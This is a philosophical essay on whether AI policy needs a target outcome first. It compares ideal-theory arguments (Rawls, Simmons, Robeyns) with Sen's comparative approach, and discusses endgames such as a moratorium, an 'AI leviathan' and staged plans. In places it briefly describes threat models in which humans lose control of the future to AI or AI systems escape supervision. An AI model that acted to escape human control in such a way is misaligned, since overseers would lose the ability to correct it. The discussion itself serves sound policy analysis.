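# Whether a target outcome for advanced AI can guide policy now

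## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A target outcome for advanced AI is a future that someone describes and wants policy to bring about. Some target outcomes are end states, which their supporters regard as final, such as an ideal society after the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking). Others are intermediate states, which people value because good futures can still be reached from them. Researchers, company heads and officials disagree about whether they have to settle on a target before they choose today's AI policies. Political philosophers have had a similar dispute for longer, over whether reformers need a picture of the perfectly just society to improve their own. Much of the vocabulary for the AI question comes from that dispute.

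The question arises, for example, in deciding whether to slow the training of the most capable AI systems. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay is at least six weeks. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted more time to work on the model's security and alignment, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend.

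People argue about such delays by describing possible futures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, begins with a world in which AI cures most major diseases within five to ten years and democracy and freedom revive. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of this future or hand the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless, so developers must slow down. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run Anthropic's rival OpenAI, reason similarly in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to maximise human empowerment and leave people in control, and they give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

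If the same desired future can be a reason for both building advanced AI and limiting it, then wanting that future is not enough to determine how fast development should go. Someone who wants people to stay in control might favour a delay of six weeks, two years or no delay. But it is hard to see how anyone could argue for or against a delay without some view about which futures are better.

### Necessity and sufficiency

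There are two claims here, and people who hold one often write as though they had shown the other:

Necessity: nobody can choose well among today's AI policies without first having a target outcome.

Sufficiency is the claim that people have everything they need to choose a policy once they have a target outcome and know what each available policy would probably lead to.

Governments and companies already choose policies without a target, so Necessity has to be a claim about choosing well. The word "first" also matters, because a target might help people who already have other ways of choosing, and that would not establish Necessity. Sufficiency assumes that forecasts of each policy's effects are available, since a description of a good future can't guide a regulator on licensing rules unless the regulator also knows what those rules do. The open question is whether someone with both a target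 and the forecasts would need anything else to choose a policy.

The claims are logically independent. Someone might compare AI policy to travel, which requires a destination but also a road, money and some idea of which risks are worth running. That person accepts Necessity and rejects Sufficiency. One clear case of a well-grounded choice that rests on no target would refute Necessity. Finding two people who share a target and every forecast but still reasonably choose different policies would refute Sufficiency.

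People give four answers to the practical question. Some want to fix the end state and work backwards from it. Others would compare the available options without setting a target. A third group aims at an intermediate state, such as viatopia, some writers' term for a society well placed to find its way to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. A fourth would choose policies that do acceptably under many different end states. Only the first answer commits its supporters to the strongest version of Necessity, which requires the target to be final.

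### Describing, ranking, predicting and choosing

Much of the confusion comes from treating four separate tasks as one. To keep them apart, let O be the set of possible outcomes and A the set of policies that someone could actually adopt.

- To describe the best outcome is to pick out one member of O, call it o*, and to say what it is like.
- To rank outcomes is to say, for any x and y in O, which is better, and perhaps by how much.
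- To predict is to give, for each policy a in A, the probability P(o | a) that outcome o follows.
- To choose is to select one policy from A in the light of the ranking, the predictions and any limits on what one may permissibly do.

Identifying the best outcome leaves most of the ranking undecided. Suppose there are only four possible futures: a flourishing world, a safe but much poorer one, a lasting dictatorship, and extinction. Someone who knows only that the flourishing world is best could still rank the other three in any of six orders. This matters for policy because most policies carry some chance of missing the best outcome, so anyone choosing between them has to consider what would happen instead.

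People can also rank outcomes without first describing the best one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and lose human control over what comes next. This ranks one outcome above another, though neither is anyone's idea of utopia.

Much of the apparent disagreement about ends is disagreement about P(o | a). Amodei bases his case for slowing down on a forecast, in a passage that appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and used the time to work on alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds a more general prediction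 that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, and is far from fixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that Amodei asserts this connection between good conduct and good results without arguing for it. That complaint would still apply if Mowshowitz shared all of Amodei's hopes for medicine and democracy.

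Which policies belong in A is also a factual question. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert judged that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. If so, a worldwide slowdown may not belong in A, no matter how good the resulting world would be.

The choice comes last, and agreement on the earlier tasks may not settle it. Altman wants limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, but in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted he calls the question of how much smarter "very deep" and leaves it to society. A sentence like "we want people in control, so we must pause" goes directly from a description to a choice, and a reader who wants to dispute it has to find out whether the speaker has made a forecast, a comparison or neither.

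### Ideal and non-ideal theory

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the modern debate its terms, ideal and non-ideal theory, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society and rests on two assumptions, which the political philosopher Laura Valentini sets out in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012). The first, full compliance, is that everyone does what justice demands of them. The second, favourable conditions, is that the society is economically and socially developed enough to realise justice. Non-ideal theory drops one or both assumptions and asks what to do when people act unjustly or circumstances are harsh.

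Rawls looked for the best principles that people could live by, taking as given some general facts of human life, including that resources are moderately scarce and that people are only somewhat altruistic. The philosopher Amy Berg, in *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (2019), quotes his summary that ideal theory offers "a conception of a just society that we are to achieve if we can".

He also held that ideal theory comes first. Non-ideal theory works out how to reach a long-term goal, usually in gradual steps, and he thought it had no aim until someone had identified that goal "at least in outline". This is Necessity applied to justice, though "at least in outline" softens it. Rawls did not endorse Sufficiency, since he treated non-ideal theory as further work. Berg points out that Rawls's two principles of justice do not entail any single type of economic system. Two of his followers could therefore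 agree completely about the ideal and still disagree about whether to nationalise an industry. The economist Amartya Sen later denied both claims, arguing that a theory of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for telling which changes would make the world more just.

Philosophers who argue about ideal theory are often arguing about different things, and Valentini separates three contrasts that share the name.

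The distinction between full and partial compliance concerns what people owe when others fail to do their part. Valentini imagines a rich woman, Sandra, whose fair share of giving would end poverty if everyone else gave theirs. The others do not, and since Sandra could help many more people at little cost to herself, she should probably give more than her share. Jason could protest against the unjust jailing of an activist, but nobody will join him, and alone he would achieve nothing except hostility towards himself, so it is not obvious that he has to protest. No single rule covers both cases. AI companies face a version of this problem. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage. It also says that it often makes such decisions without knowing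 whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Whether a company that pauses alone is more like Sandra or Jason depends on how much its pause achieves when others do not join.

Utopian and realistic theories differ in which facts they take as given. At one extreme, the philosopher G. A. Cohen held that principles of justice depend on no facts, and that facts enter only when people decide what to do. Political realists, at the other, build selfishness, corruption and existing power into their theories. Valentini imagines a world in which justice requires the wealthy to give away 60 per cent of their income. A theory adjusted for their selfishness might set the requirement at 1 per cent, which they may actually pay, but it would conceal how badly they are behaving. She concludes, sensibly, that how many facts a theory should take as given depends on the question it has to answer.

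The contrast between end-state and transitional theories is about whether a theory should identify the perfect society or look for improvements without necessarily finding the optimum. The dispute about target outcomes for AI is mainly of this kind. The other two contrasts become relevant when someone objects that rival companies will not cooperate or that a proposed end state is unrealistic about human nature.

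Ideals can also be distinguished by how they are used. The philosopher Jacob Barrett identifies three practical roles. As a benchmark, an ideal lets people judge societies by how far those societies fall short of it. As a target, it is a long-term goal for which people might give up some improvement now. As a gauge, it helps people decide which responses to injustice are permissible. For example, members of a democratic movement may hold that they must run the movement democratically.

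One possible ideal for AI is a world in which no single person or company holds overwhelming power. In September, Altman warned of two disasters, one in which a person or company gains such power and one in which humans lose control of the future to AI. A critic could use this ideal as a benchmark and mark down a licensing scheme that leaves only one company in the field. A government could use it as a target and accept slower medical progress to keep several developers in business. Used as a gauge, it might rule out a company seizing sole control of superintelligence, even if the company's leaders sincerely promised to hand the power back.

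An ideal can work in one of these roles and be useless in another. A benchmark can be abstract and out of reach, since people need it only for comparison. A target needs a route to it and enough institutional detail to show which steps lead there. "People remain in control" seems to work better as a benchmark. By that standard, a world in which nobody can correct or switch off the AI systems that run the economy is unacceptable, but the standard gives a regulator little help in deciding what to do about next year's training runs. So a successful argument for having a benchmark does not yet support Necessity, which is a claim about targets. Barrett thinks an ideal can sometimes help in all three roles but deserves priority in none.

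Deciding how much detail a target should have is also difficult. Berg argues that a fuller picture of the end state gives better guidance but wins fewer adherents, because each added principle gives people something else to disagree about. She proposes an incomplete ideal, made up of concrete features that people can accept for different theoretical reasons. Anyone who hopes that companies and governments will share a target for AI faces the same tradeoff between guidance and agreement.

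### What carries over to AI

Describing, ranking, predicting and choosing are as distinct for AI as they are for tax reform, and so are the three roles. Moral limits on how a target may be reached also apply to AI. Valentini notes that if the quick way to a just order required a civil war with great loss of life, it would be morally ruled out.

The subject matter differs much more. Rawls mostly asked about the institutions of a single society, which he treated as closed off from others for simplicity. That simplification fails for advanced AI, which comes out of competition between companies and between states. A target for AI also has to cover more than justice, including whether humanity survives, how well people live, what they discover, and perhaps how they treat minds unlike their own. Some of these outcomes are still easy to compare, since nearly everyone ranks survival above extinction.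 But other comparisons have no counterpart in the debate about domestic justice, so two people with the same views about fair institutions may still disagree over whether a slow and safe century is better than a fast and risky one.

Policymakers also have less time to act on AI. Rawls could expect gradual reform, with each generation learning from the last one's errors, whereas Amodei treats one or two extra years as enough to change the risk greatly. A short timetable does not clearly favour either side, because it makes it urgent to know what outcome to aim for but leaves little chance that anyone will finish a theory of the best society before the decisions must be made.

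Lock-in is a change that makes later correction impossible or very difficult. Ordinary politics has mild cases, such as a constitutional clause that forbids its own amendment, or a subsidy that creates a lobby strong enough to defend it. Both disasters Altman described could be far more durable. The possibility of lock-in makes it more dangerous to drift without a target, because a society may drift into something it cannot leave. It adds at least as much to the danger of pursuing a mistaken target, since a society that reaches one will not be able to turn back.

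Existential security is the usual name for a lasting state in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is negligible. It is a natural intermediate state because it leaves open what people will do with a secure world. But it can coexist with lock-in. An agency with the power to stop every dangerous training run on Earth might bring the risk of extinction close to zero, but if nobody could later reform or dissolve the agency, its mistakes would last as long as the security did.

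## The case for fixing the end state first

Rawls thought that reformers have no aim until someone has identified their long-term goal. The political philosopher A. John Simmons defends setting the goal first in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He argues that a reform counts as progress towards justice only if it helps a society become fully just in the end. A reform might remove one injustice and still make full justice harder to reach, and nobody can tell which reforms do this without some idea of what full justice is. Simmons also asks whether a reform is permissible, politically possible and likely to work.

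Simmons pictures societies as places in a mountain range, where greater height means greater justice. Climbers who want to reach the highest summit but walk uphill from wherever they are may end up on a lower peak and have to come down again. They would do better to find out first where the summit is. Wiens (2014) describes the general view that ideals set targets for people to aim for, if only in small steps, and also help settle how to evaluate the reforms along the way.

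The order of reforms matters when they interact. Some people who favour both open borders and a generous welfare state worry that opening the borders first would reduce support for welfare and prevent the second reform. Similarly, a government might want both a strong AI industry and strict inspection of AI companies. If it builds up the industry first, the companies may become powerful enough to block inspections. Each reform looks like an improvement on its own, so a government that considers them one at a time has no reason to notice the problem.

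Robeyns (2010), in *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?*, develops this defence in reply to Sen. She agrees with him that a theory of perfect justice is not enough to guide action, and that nobody needs one to see that training child soldiers is unjust. But she thinks people need one in less obvious cases. Many citizens of liberal societies believe their country has already achieved justice between men and women, and to assess that belief they need principles describing a fully just relation between the sexes.

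Claims about human control of AI raise a similar difficulty. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Four visions of Transformative AI success* that the less people understand what their AI helpers are doing, the less anyone can say that people are really in control. If a company's staff approve every decision its AI systems make but understand few of them, whether the staff are in control depends on what full control would involve.

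Robeyns also argues that reformers need a "navigation map" of the whole path from where they are to where they want to be. Suppose a fully just society would score 100 and a society now scores 50. It can move either to state B, which scores 70, or to state S, which scores 55. Anyone who compares only these two will choose B. But the best state it can reach from B scores 80, while from S it can reach one that scores 95. The reformers therefore have a reason to choose S, even though it is worse at first. Robeyns doesn't think people need to have worked out every detail of the ideal, and those who disagree about the ideal can each use their own.

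### Theories of victory

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis argued that AI governance needs a theory of victory. The term comes from warfare, where it means a description of victory and a broad strategy for achieving it. The group calls the desired outcome an endgame, and its argument begins with advice from the chess champion José Raúl Capablanca, who told players to study endings before anything else. He wrote that players can master endings in isolation but have to study openings and middlegames in relation to the endings.

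Capablanca's advice to study endings first makes sense because a chess player can reason backwards. She can learn which positions win when only a few pieces are left. A middlegame move is good if it leads to one of those positions, and an opening is good if it leads to a middlegame from which she can reach one. If she knows nothing about endings, she can't tell whether it was worth giving up a pawn for an attack.

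Convergence Analysis also mentions the London system, a chess opening that beginners can play without thinking much about the opponent's replies. Learning it is often easier than learning to avoid every trap separately. The group suggests that bringing about one good end state might likewise be easier than dealing with misuse, loss of control and every other danger from AI one by one.

The comparison with chess has three weaknesses. The rules of chess define checkmate, and both players accept them, but no rule defines victory for AI policy. Endings are also the simplest part of chess, because few pieces remain, whereas the world after superintelligence is the part of the AI problem that people understand least. Finally, the London system is an arrangement for the first few moves that can lead to many different endings, so it is more like an intermediate state than an end state.

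The first of two tests for an endgame is whether it provides existential security from AI. Convergence Analysis argues that any risk that is more than negligible will almost certainly lead to catastrophe eventually. If the risk is r every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The group wants the expected time to failure to be several hundred or several thousand years. That may be too lenient, because an expected time of 1,000 years corresponds to a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or almost 10 per cent a century.

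An endgame also has to preserve humanity's options. The group rejects both a lasting dictatorship and a mediocre society that nobody could improve, even though either could be secure. It wants time for what it calls a "long reflection", in which people work out what relationship with AI they want in the long run.

The strategy has to meet separate criteria. It must be plausible, and Convergence Analysis thinks a plan to persuade every major AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily is not. It must also be prescriptive, meaning that it tells people what to do. The hope that an unexpected technical barrier will halt AI development may turn out to be right, but it isn't a strategy because it doesn't prescribe any action.

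Finally, the whole theory should be robust, meaning that it should work whether powerful AI arrives soon or late, improves gradually or suddenly, and is easy or hard to make safe. The group expects that a robust theory will probably consist of conditional plans, with different endgames for different scenarios. Robustness is a sensible requirement, but it weakens the case for fixing the end state first, because a government could have excellent conditional plans and not yet know which endgame it would pursue.

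### Three candidate endgames

Convergence Analysis discusses three theories of victory and does not choose between them.

Under a moratorium, countries agree to indefinitely prevent anyone from developing AI beyond a certain threshold. The group quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for a worldwide ban with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, to be lowered as training methods became more efficient. A moratorium would give security for as long as it lasted, and humanity could lift it once robust safeguards existed. But it would need tighter international control of computing power than countries have ever agreed to. The group finds precedents for both success and failure. Since the Cold War, countries have mostly prevented the spread of nuclear weapons, but they have coordinated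 badly on climate change.

The second candidate is an "AI leviathan", meaning a single AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that could stop anyone else from developing dangerous AI. The first developer might set it up alone, or several countries might set it up together. A leviathan would solve the enforcement problem but create a risk of lock-in. Letting people keep control of it would reduce that risk, but a malicious or unwise group might then take control.

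Convergence Analysis says a leviathan is not worth the risk if the first such system is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without one. This seems to compare the wrong probabilities. Suppose the system has a 20 per cent chance of having bad goals and a moratorium has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. Under the rule, the leviathan is not worth the risk, although it has an 80 per cent chance of having acceptable goals. The more relevant comparison is between that 80 per cent and the moratorium's 10 per cent, though it still leaves out how bad each kind of failure would be and whether people could try again after a moratorium collapsed.

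Defensive acceleration is a plan to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, until defence has a lasting advantage. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, introduced the term in 2023. Governments could pay for research on cybersecurity, protection against disease and AI safety, and could prohibit some offensive technologies, though not forever. Profit-seeking companies have little reason to put defence first, and people often can't tell in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more. The group thinks that defensive acceleration may work better alongside another theory, such as a moratorium, than on its own.

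None of these endgames is an ideal society. Convergence Analysis says that an endgame keeps human flourishing possible but does not describe it. So the group has argued for a target outcome, but an intermediate one. An ideal theorist such as Simmons wants to know what the ideal society is, while existential security is closer to a safe state in which people can look for it.

### A plan in stages

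*A Narrow Path* plans backwards from a stated goal. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, first published the plan in October 2024. Its authors, Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, want humanity eventually to have very powerful AI that stays under human control. They think this requires a much better science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and that the science will take many years to develop. Countries will hold back for that long only if international institutions stop their rivals from racing ahead. They will not have time to create those institutions if someone builds superintelligence first.

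The stages therefore begin with what is most urgent. In the first stage, safety, governments introduce laws and licensing to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, including a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. The next stage, stability, adds an international system so that the national rules survive rivalry between states. In the last stage, flourishing, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

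The goal of *A Narrow Path* explains why its first ban is for 20 years and why a research programme follows. But someone who never wants powerful AI could support the ban just as strongly, and would disagree only about what should come after it. Although the last stage is called "flourishing", it is mainly about how to make AI controllable. *A Narrow Path* leaves people to decide what kind of society to build with it.

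### Whether actors need a shared goal to work together

One reason to state a goal is that people who don't may undermine each other. Convergence Analysis worries that a policy against one danger could make another worse, and that people in AI governance may already be pursuing incompatible endgames without realising it. For example, a developer that wants to create a leviathan has to build the kind of system that supporters of a moratorium want to forbid.

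Byrnes's survey of the field supports this worry. He describes four pictures of success: AI helpers that do what people want, autonomous AI that does what it thinks best, human brains made much more capable by technology, and a world that doesn't build transformative AI at all. People with the first picture tend to work on supervising AI or testing it for dangerous abilities. Byrnes plans for the second, although he has mixed feelings about making it happen. He studies the social instincts that make people care about each other, hoping that developers could give AI something similar. If people can never closely supervise future AI, some of the work on supervision will be useless.

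But people can also cooperate when they want different things. Byrnes describes the opponents of transformative AI as an uneasy coalition of people who want to delay it until researchers know how to make it safe and people who never want it. Both groups can support the same ban this year, and they will come into conflict only if researchers solve the safety problem. Some work is also useful for more than one target outcome. Byrnes thinks, for instance, that secure simulated environments for testing AI would help whether the goal is to build helpers or autonomous systems.

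A shared goal doesn't guarantee that people will work together. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell proposed that an international authority should have the sole power to make atomic bombs. Albert Einstein also wanted to end national nuclear rivalry, through a world government. But Russell thought the United States could use its temporary monopoly to impose disarmament, and was willing to accept one or two short wars, while Einstein thought a preventive war would ruin Europe. A president could not have followed both men's advice, even though their goals were similar.

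The argument from coherence therefore shows that stating a target is useful, because it helps people find conflicts early, but not that a target is necessary. Two organisations can cooperate if their plans for the next few years are compatible.

### Whether urgent problems need a final goal to put them in order

A government facing cyberattacks, job losses, biological weapons and the possible loss of control over AI can't give them all its full attention, so it has to decide what to do first. Supporters of a target say it can decide well only if it knows what outcome it wants. In *Are there any semi-detailed future scenarios where we win?*, a forum user compares the situation to crossing an unknown sea. Sailors should avoid the rocks, but without a clear destination they may still be heading in entirely the wrong direction. The philosopher William MacAskill also rejects piecemeal problem-solving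 in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, although he thinks aiming at a narrow ideal would be a mistake too.

A government can often decide which problems to address first without choosing a target outcome. It can ask how much harm each problem could do, how soon, and whether anyone could undo it. If criminals were about to use an AI system to make a deadly virus, officials would not need a theory of the best society to see that stopping them should come before writing next year's advertising rules.

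The choice is harder when solving one problem now makes a better solution to another impossible later. Robeyns's example is one of these cases, and she is right that comparing only the first steps would be a mistake. But the fully just society, with its score of 100, has no effect on the choice in her example, because neither route reaches it. The reformers need to know that B leads to 80 and S to 95, and they would have the same reason to choose S if they had never thought about what would score 100. The example shows that people have to look beyond the first steps, but not that they have to look all the way to the ideal.

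Robeyns could reply that nobody can give T a score of 95 without a conception of the ideal to measure it against. That would make the ideal a benchmark rather than a target. The example doesn't show that reformers need the ideal even as a benchmark, because they might judge T directly by how much freedom or equality people have there.

The comparison also depends on how long each state lasts. Suppose that each route spends n years in its first state and m years in its second, and that justice adds up over time. The route through B then totals 70n + 80m, and the route through S totals 55n + 95m. The difference in favour of S is 15(m − n), so S is better only if the second state lasts longer than the first. If the first state lasted 40 years and the second only 20, the reformers should choose B. They could know which society is ideal without knowing how long either state would last.

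People who set priorities need some view of what today's choices could lead to and which of those results are better. A target is a convenient way to organise that view, especially when many people have to work together for a long time. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* makes a similarly modest claim, that hopeful stories can guide and spur progress.

### Whether a stable good state exists

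Some policies make sense only if a good and lasting state after advanced AI is possible. The usual argument for building superintelligence carefully, rather than refusing to build it, is that the benefits will be enormous once people have dealt with the dangers. But if every good arrangement would soon break down, care might only postpone a bad outcome. This argument matters more for people who would rather not discuss the end state, because they may already be relying on an assumption about it.

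The organisers of a 2025 workshop on the world after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) looked for such a state. One of them wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there". The organiser said that nobody had proposed an especially plausible course of events in which AGI arrives and human interests still count, and that the best plan seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. One reader replied that nothing better may exist if developers keep their present aims for AI, because only capital would matter in a world without work. The reader suggested making access to AI depend on something other than money, but admitted that this would be hard to agree on.

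Byrnes explains why even a world of obedient AI assistants might not last. People who let their AI make fast decisions without supervision would gain more resources than people who insisted on checking each decision, and human control might disappear as a result. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that people will stay in control of the future, including OpenAI's leaders.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey, groups the available visions and examines their assumptions. Heads of AI companies often describe a future in which AI cures diseases and provides clean energy. The author doubts that a world could stop there, since someone would probably push further. Abundance would not end every conflict either, because people also compete for status, and only some of them can have more of it than others, however rich everyone becomes.

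More detailed visions have weak points of their own:

- Abundance might make cooperation more attractive than war. This requires that defence is easier than attack, and that the most powerful actors care more about having enough than about having everything.
- Different communities might live by their own values, with everyone free to leave. Somebody would have to protect the right to leave against very powerful AI, and nobody could be free to leave that protector's authority.
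- Humans might make a lasting bargain with superintelligent AI and keep part of the universe for themselves. They would need some leverage, and a way to know that the AI would keep its word. If they could read its mind well enough to know that, they could probably have built an AI that shared their values in the first place.

None of this proves that a stable good state is impossible. People have thought seriously about the question for only a short time, so their failure to describe one is weak evidence that none exists. Humanity may also not need a single lasting arrangement. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent in the first year and then falls by a twentieth every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 per cent. People could replace their institutions repeatedly in this example, as long as they kept reducing the risk quickly enough.

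Showing that a good state is possible is also different from deciding to aim for it. An economist could show that a world of separate communities would be stable, yet not want to live in one. The argument from existence therefore establishes a narrower requirement than Necessity: anyone who recommends a policy because it would lead to a lasting good future needs evidence that such a future is possible. This applies to a permanent moratorium as much as to superintelligence, because countries might abandon the moratorium. It doesn't apply to a policy whose other benefits are enough to justify it, such as preventing criminals from stealing an AI system next year.

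Even if a stable good state exists, people may have no safe way to reach it. The survey finds that positive visions tend to lack a theory of transition. They describe how the world works once it has settled down, but say little about the period when AI is becoming much more powerful, the institutions for cooperation are unfinished, and it is unclear who will hold power. The survey's author thinks most bad outcomes would happen in this period, so the visions leave out the part that people could most readily act on. Convergence Analysis has the opposite gap, since it asks for a strategy but doesn't cover the good society that would follow.

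The missing part could change which actions a vision supports. Suppose two companies both want a world in which no one holds overwhelming power. Each may fear that the other will seize control in a last scramble before that world arrives, and conclude that it has to seize control first.

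## The case for comparing available options without an ideal

People who can't describe a good and lasting future with advanced AI still have to decide what to do next year. Amartya Sen's work on justice suggests that they can decide well anyway. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) compares the United States as it was at the time, with more than 40 million people lacking medical insurance, to a version that has solved that problem but still has all the others. The second is clearly better, but a theory that only separates just societies from unjust ones puts both in the same category, because neither is perfectly just.

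In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen makes two objections to theories that begin with the perfectly just society. One is that careful and impartial people may never agree on what that society is. He imagines three children who want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys, and Carla made it. Someone who cares most about happiness would tend to favour Anne, an egalitarian would choose Bob, and a libertarian would choose Carla. All three principles are impartial, and Sen doubts that anyone could show, without being arbitrary, that one must always prevail.

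His other objection is that the ideal would be redundant even if everyone agreed on it. People choosing between policies need to compare the ones they could adopt, and Sen argues that identifying a perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing so. He says it isn't sufficient because knowing which society is ideal doesn't establish how the alternatives rank. That would be a problem even for someone who could predict every policy's effects.

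### What the mountains and paintings show

Sen points out that knowing Everest is the highest mountain in the world does not help anyone work out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. He adds that it would be very odd to believe, in general, that nobody can compare two things without first identifying the best thing of that kind.

Someone might try to bring Everest in by asking how far each mountain falls short of it. Everest is 8,849 metres high, McKinley 6,190 and Kilimanjaro 5,895, so the shortfalls are 2,659 and 2,954 metres. But Everest's height cancels out when we compare them:

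(8,849 − 5,895) − (8,849 − 6,190) = 6,190 − 5,895 = 295

McKinley is 295 metres higher than Kilimanjaro, and would be even if Everest did not exist. The example shows that a comparison can be independent of the best item even when everybody knows what the best item is. That is enough to refute the general belief, which Sen calls odd, that two alternatives can't sensibly be compared without first identifying the best one, but it doesn't show that justice is like height in this respect.

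In the book's painting example, Sen supposes that the *Mona Lisa* is the perfect picture and says that this would not help us choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Paintings differ in many ways, and knowing that one is best doesn't tell us which of its qualities matter or how much. The example therefore illustrates better than the mountains do that an ideal isn't enough to rank other options. It also shows that people can compare things without a single scale, and perhaps without any idea of perfection.

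But collectors don't have to justify their taste to anyone, whereas a government that restricts AI companies owes reasons to those companies and the public. A review in La Vie des idées (2010) points out a similar weakness in the mountain example. People who compare mountains already agree to measure height, but in questions of justice, deciding whether to measure liberty or collective happiness is part of the problem.

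This reply correctly shows that comparisons need a standard of measurement. But people can agree to compare mountains by height before anyone has found Everest. Whether they can also agree on a standard for justice before identifying an ideal depends on what they use to settle the hard cases.

### Rawls and the hard cases

Valentini argues in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing About Justice?* that Sen misreads Rawls when he presents him as the leading example of a philosopher who describes perfect institutions and neglects comparisons. She agrees that Rawls's principles state when a society is perfectly just, not when one society is more just than another. But she argues that they do not prescribe one perfect set of institutions. For example, a society with widespread racial prejudice may need affirmative action to achieve fair equality of opportunity, while the same policy would violate that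 principle in a society without prejudice.

Rawls's principles can also rank imperfect societies. Basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. So a society that violates basic liberties is less just than one that respects them, however unequal incomes are in the second. Valentini admits that the ranking has gaps, because Rawls doesn't say how to weigh one basic liberty against another. Gledhill's *In Defense of Transcendental Institutionalism* also argues that Sen's criticism fails against Rawls, properly interpreted, but succeeds against Cohen's fact-free principles.

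Valentini seems right about Rawls, but her correction supports Sen on the larger question. In her examples, people rank imperfect societies using principles and an order of priority among them, without needing to picture a society that satisfies every principle.

Valentini also objects that Sen's argument proves too much. Sen says people need no theory of perfect justice to see that torture and famine are unjust. Valentini replies that they need no theory of any kind to see this, and that theories are for cases in which intuitions are weak or conflict, such as whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some of its citizens is worse than one in which some citizens are destitute.

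Hard cases also lead Robeyns (2010), in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, to think that comparing options requires an ideal, though she agrees with Sen that an ideal is not sufficient. She compares two welfare states. The first has low taxes on earnings and many badly paid jobs with little protection. The second has high taxes, a decent minimum wage and generous benefits, but more long-term unemployment. To decide which is more just, people have to decide whether poverty or long-term unemployment is worse. Robeyns observes that in real debates they appeal to principles such as equality of opportunity, which she counts as part of an ideal theory.

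AI policy has many similar cases. A strict licensing scheme might prevent more accidents than a lenient one but leave one company with most of the market. Most people won't be able to settle that choice by intuition, so they need some view about how much concentration of power they would accept in return for greater safety. But they can hold such a view without knowing what a perfectly safe and competitive industry would look like, or whether one is possible.

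Since Robeyns allows the principles in an ideal to be vague and in tension with each other, her "ideal" is hard to distinguish from a list of criteria. She and Sen may disagree mainly about what to call such a list. Like Sen, Robeyns thinks political philosophers spend too much time on perfect justice and too little on how to make existing societies more just.

### Whether a ranking needs a best element

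A best element is an outcome ranked at least as high as every other. Identifying one therefore requires a ranking first, and there may be no best element.

Valentini mentions a ranking of this kind while defending Rawls. On a utilitarian view of justice, a society is more just the more total well-being it contains. If a society with more well-being is always possible, no society is best. A utilitarian can still rank any two societies if she knows how much well-being each contains.

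A ranking can also lack a best outcome because it leaves some pairs unranked. Sen notes that comparing outcomes two at a time is certain to identify a best one only under special conditions, such as when there are finitely many outcomes and the ranking is complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z).

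One way to rank outcomes while several principles remain in dispute is to place one outcome above another only when every principle does. Sen reasons this way about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Different critics objected that such a war needed broad international agreement, that the decision rested on bad information about Iraqi weapons, that officials had misled the public, or that the war would make the world more violent. Sen says that if each objection is enough to condemn the invasion, nobody needs to decide which matters most.

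The same method works for three imaginary AI policies, with scores out of ten:

| Policy | Safety | Freedom | Prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| R | 4 | 9 | 7 |

P is better than Q in every respect. Neither can be ranked against R until someone decides how much safety is worth. No policy ranks above both of the others, but a government that knew only these scores could still rule out Q. A description of a policy that scored ten for everything would not help it choose between P and R.

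Sen gave an example of such a gap in a 2009 talk about the book. The principles that survive criticism may not settle whether a top tax rate of 40 per cent is more just than one of 41 per cent, but they do settle whether to abolish slavery. The problem is that they may not settle some of the largest decisions in AI policy. People who disagree about how to weigh a cure for cancer ten years sooner against a slightly higher risk of extinction can't leave the question open as they could with one percentage point of tax.

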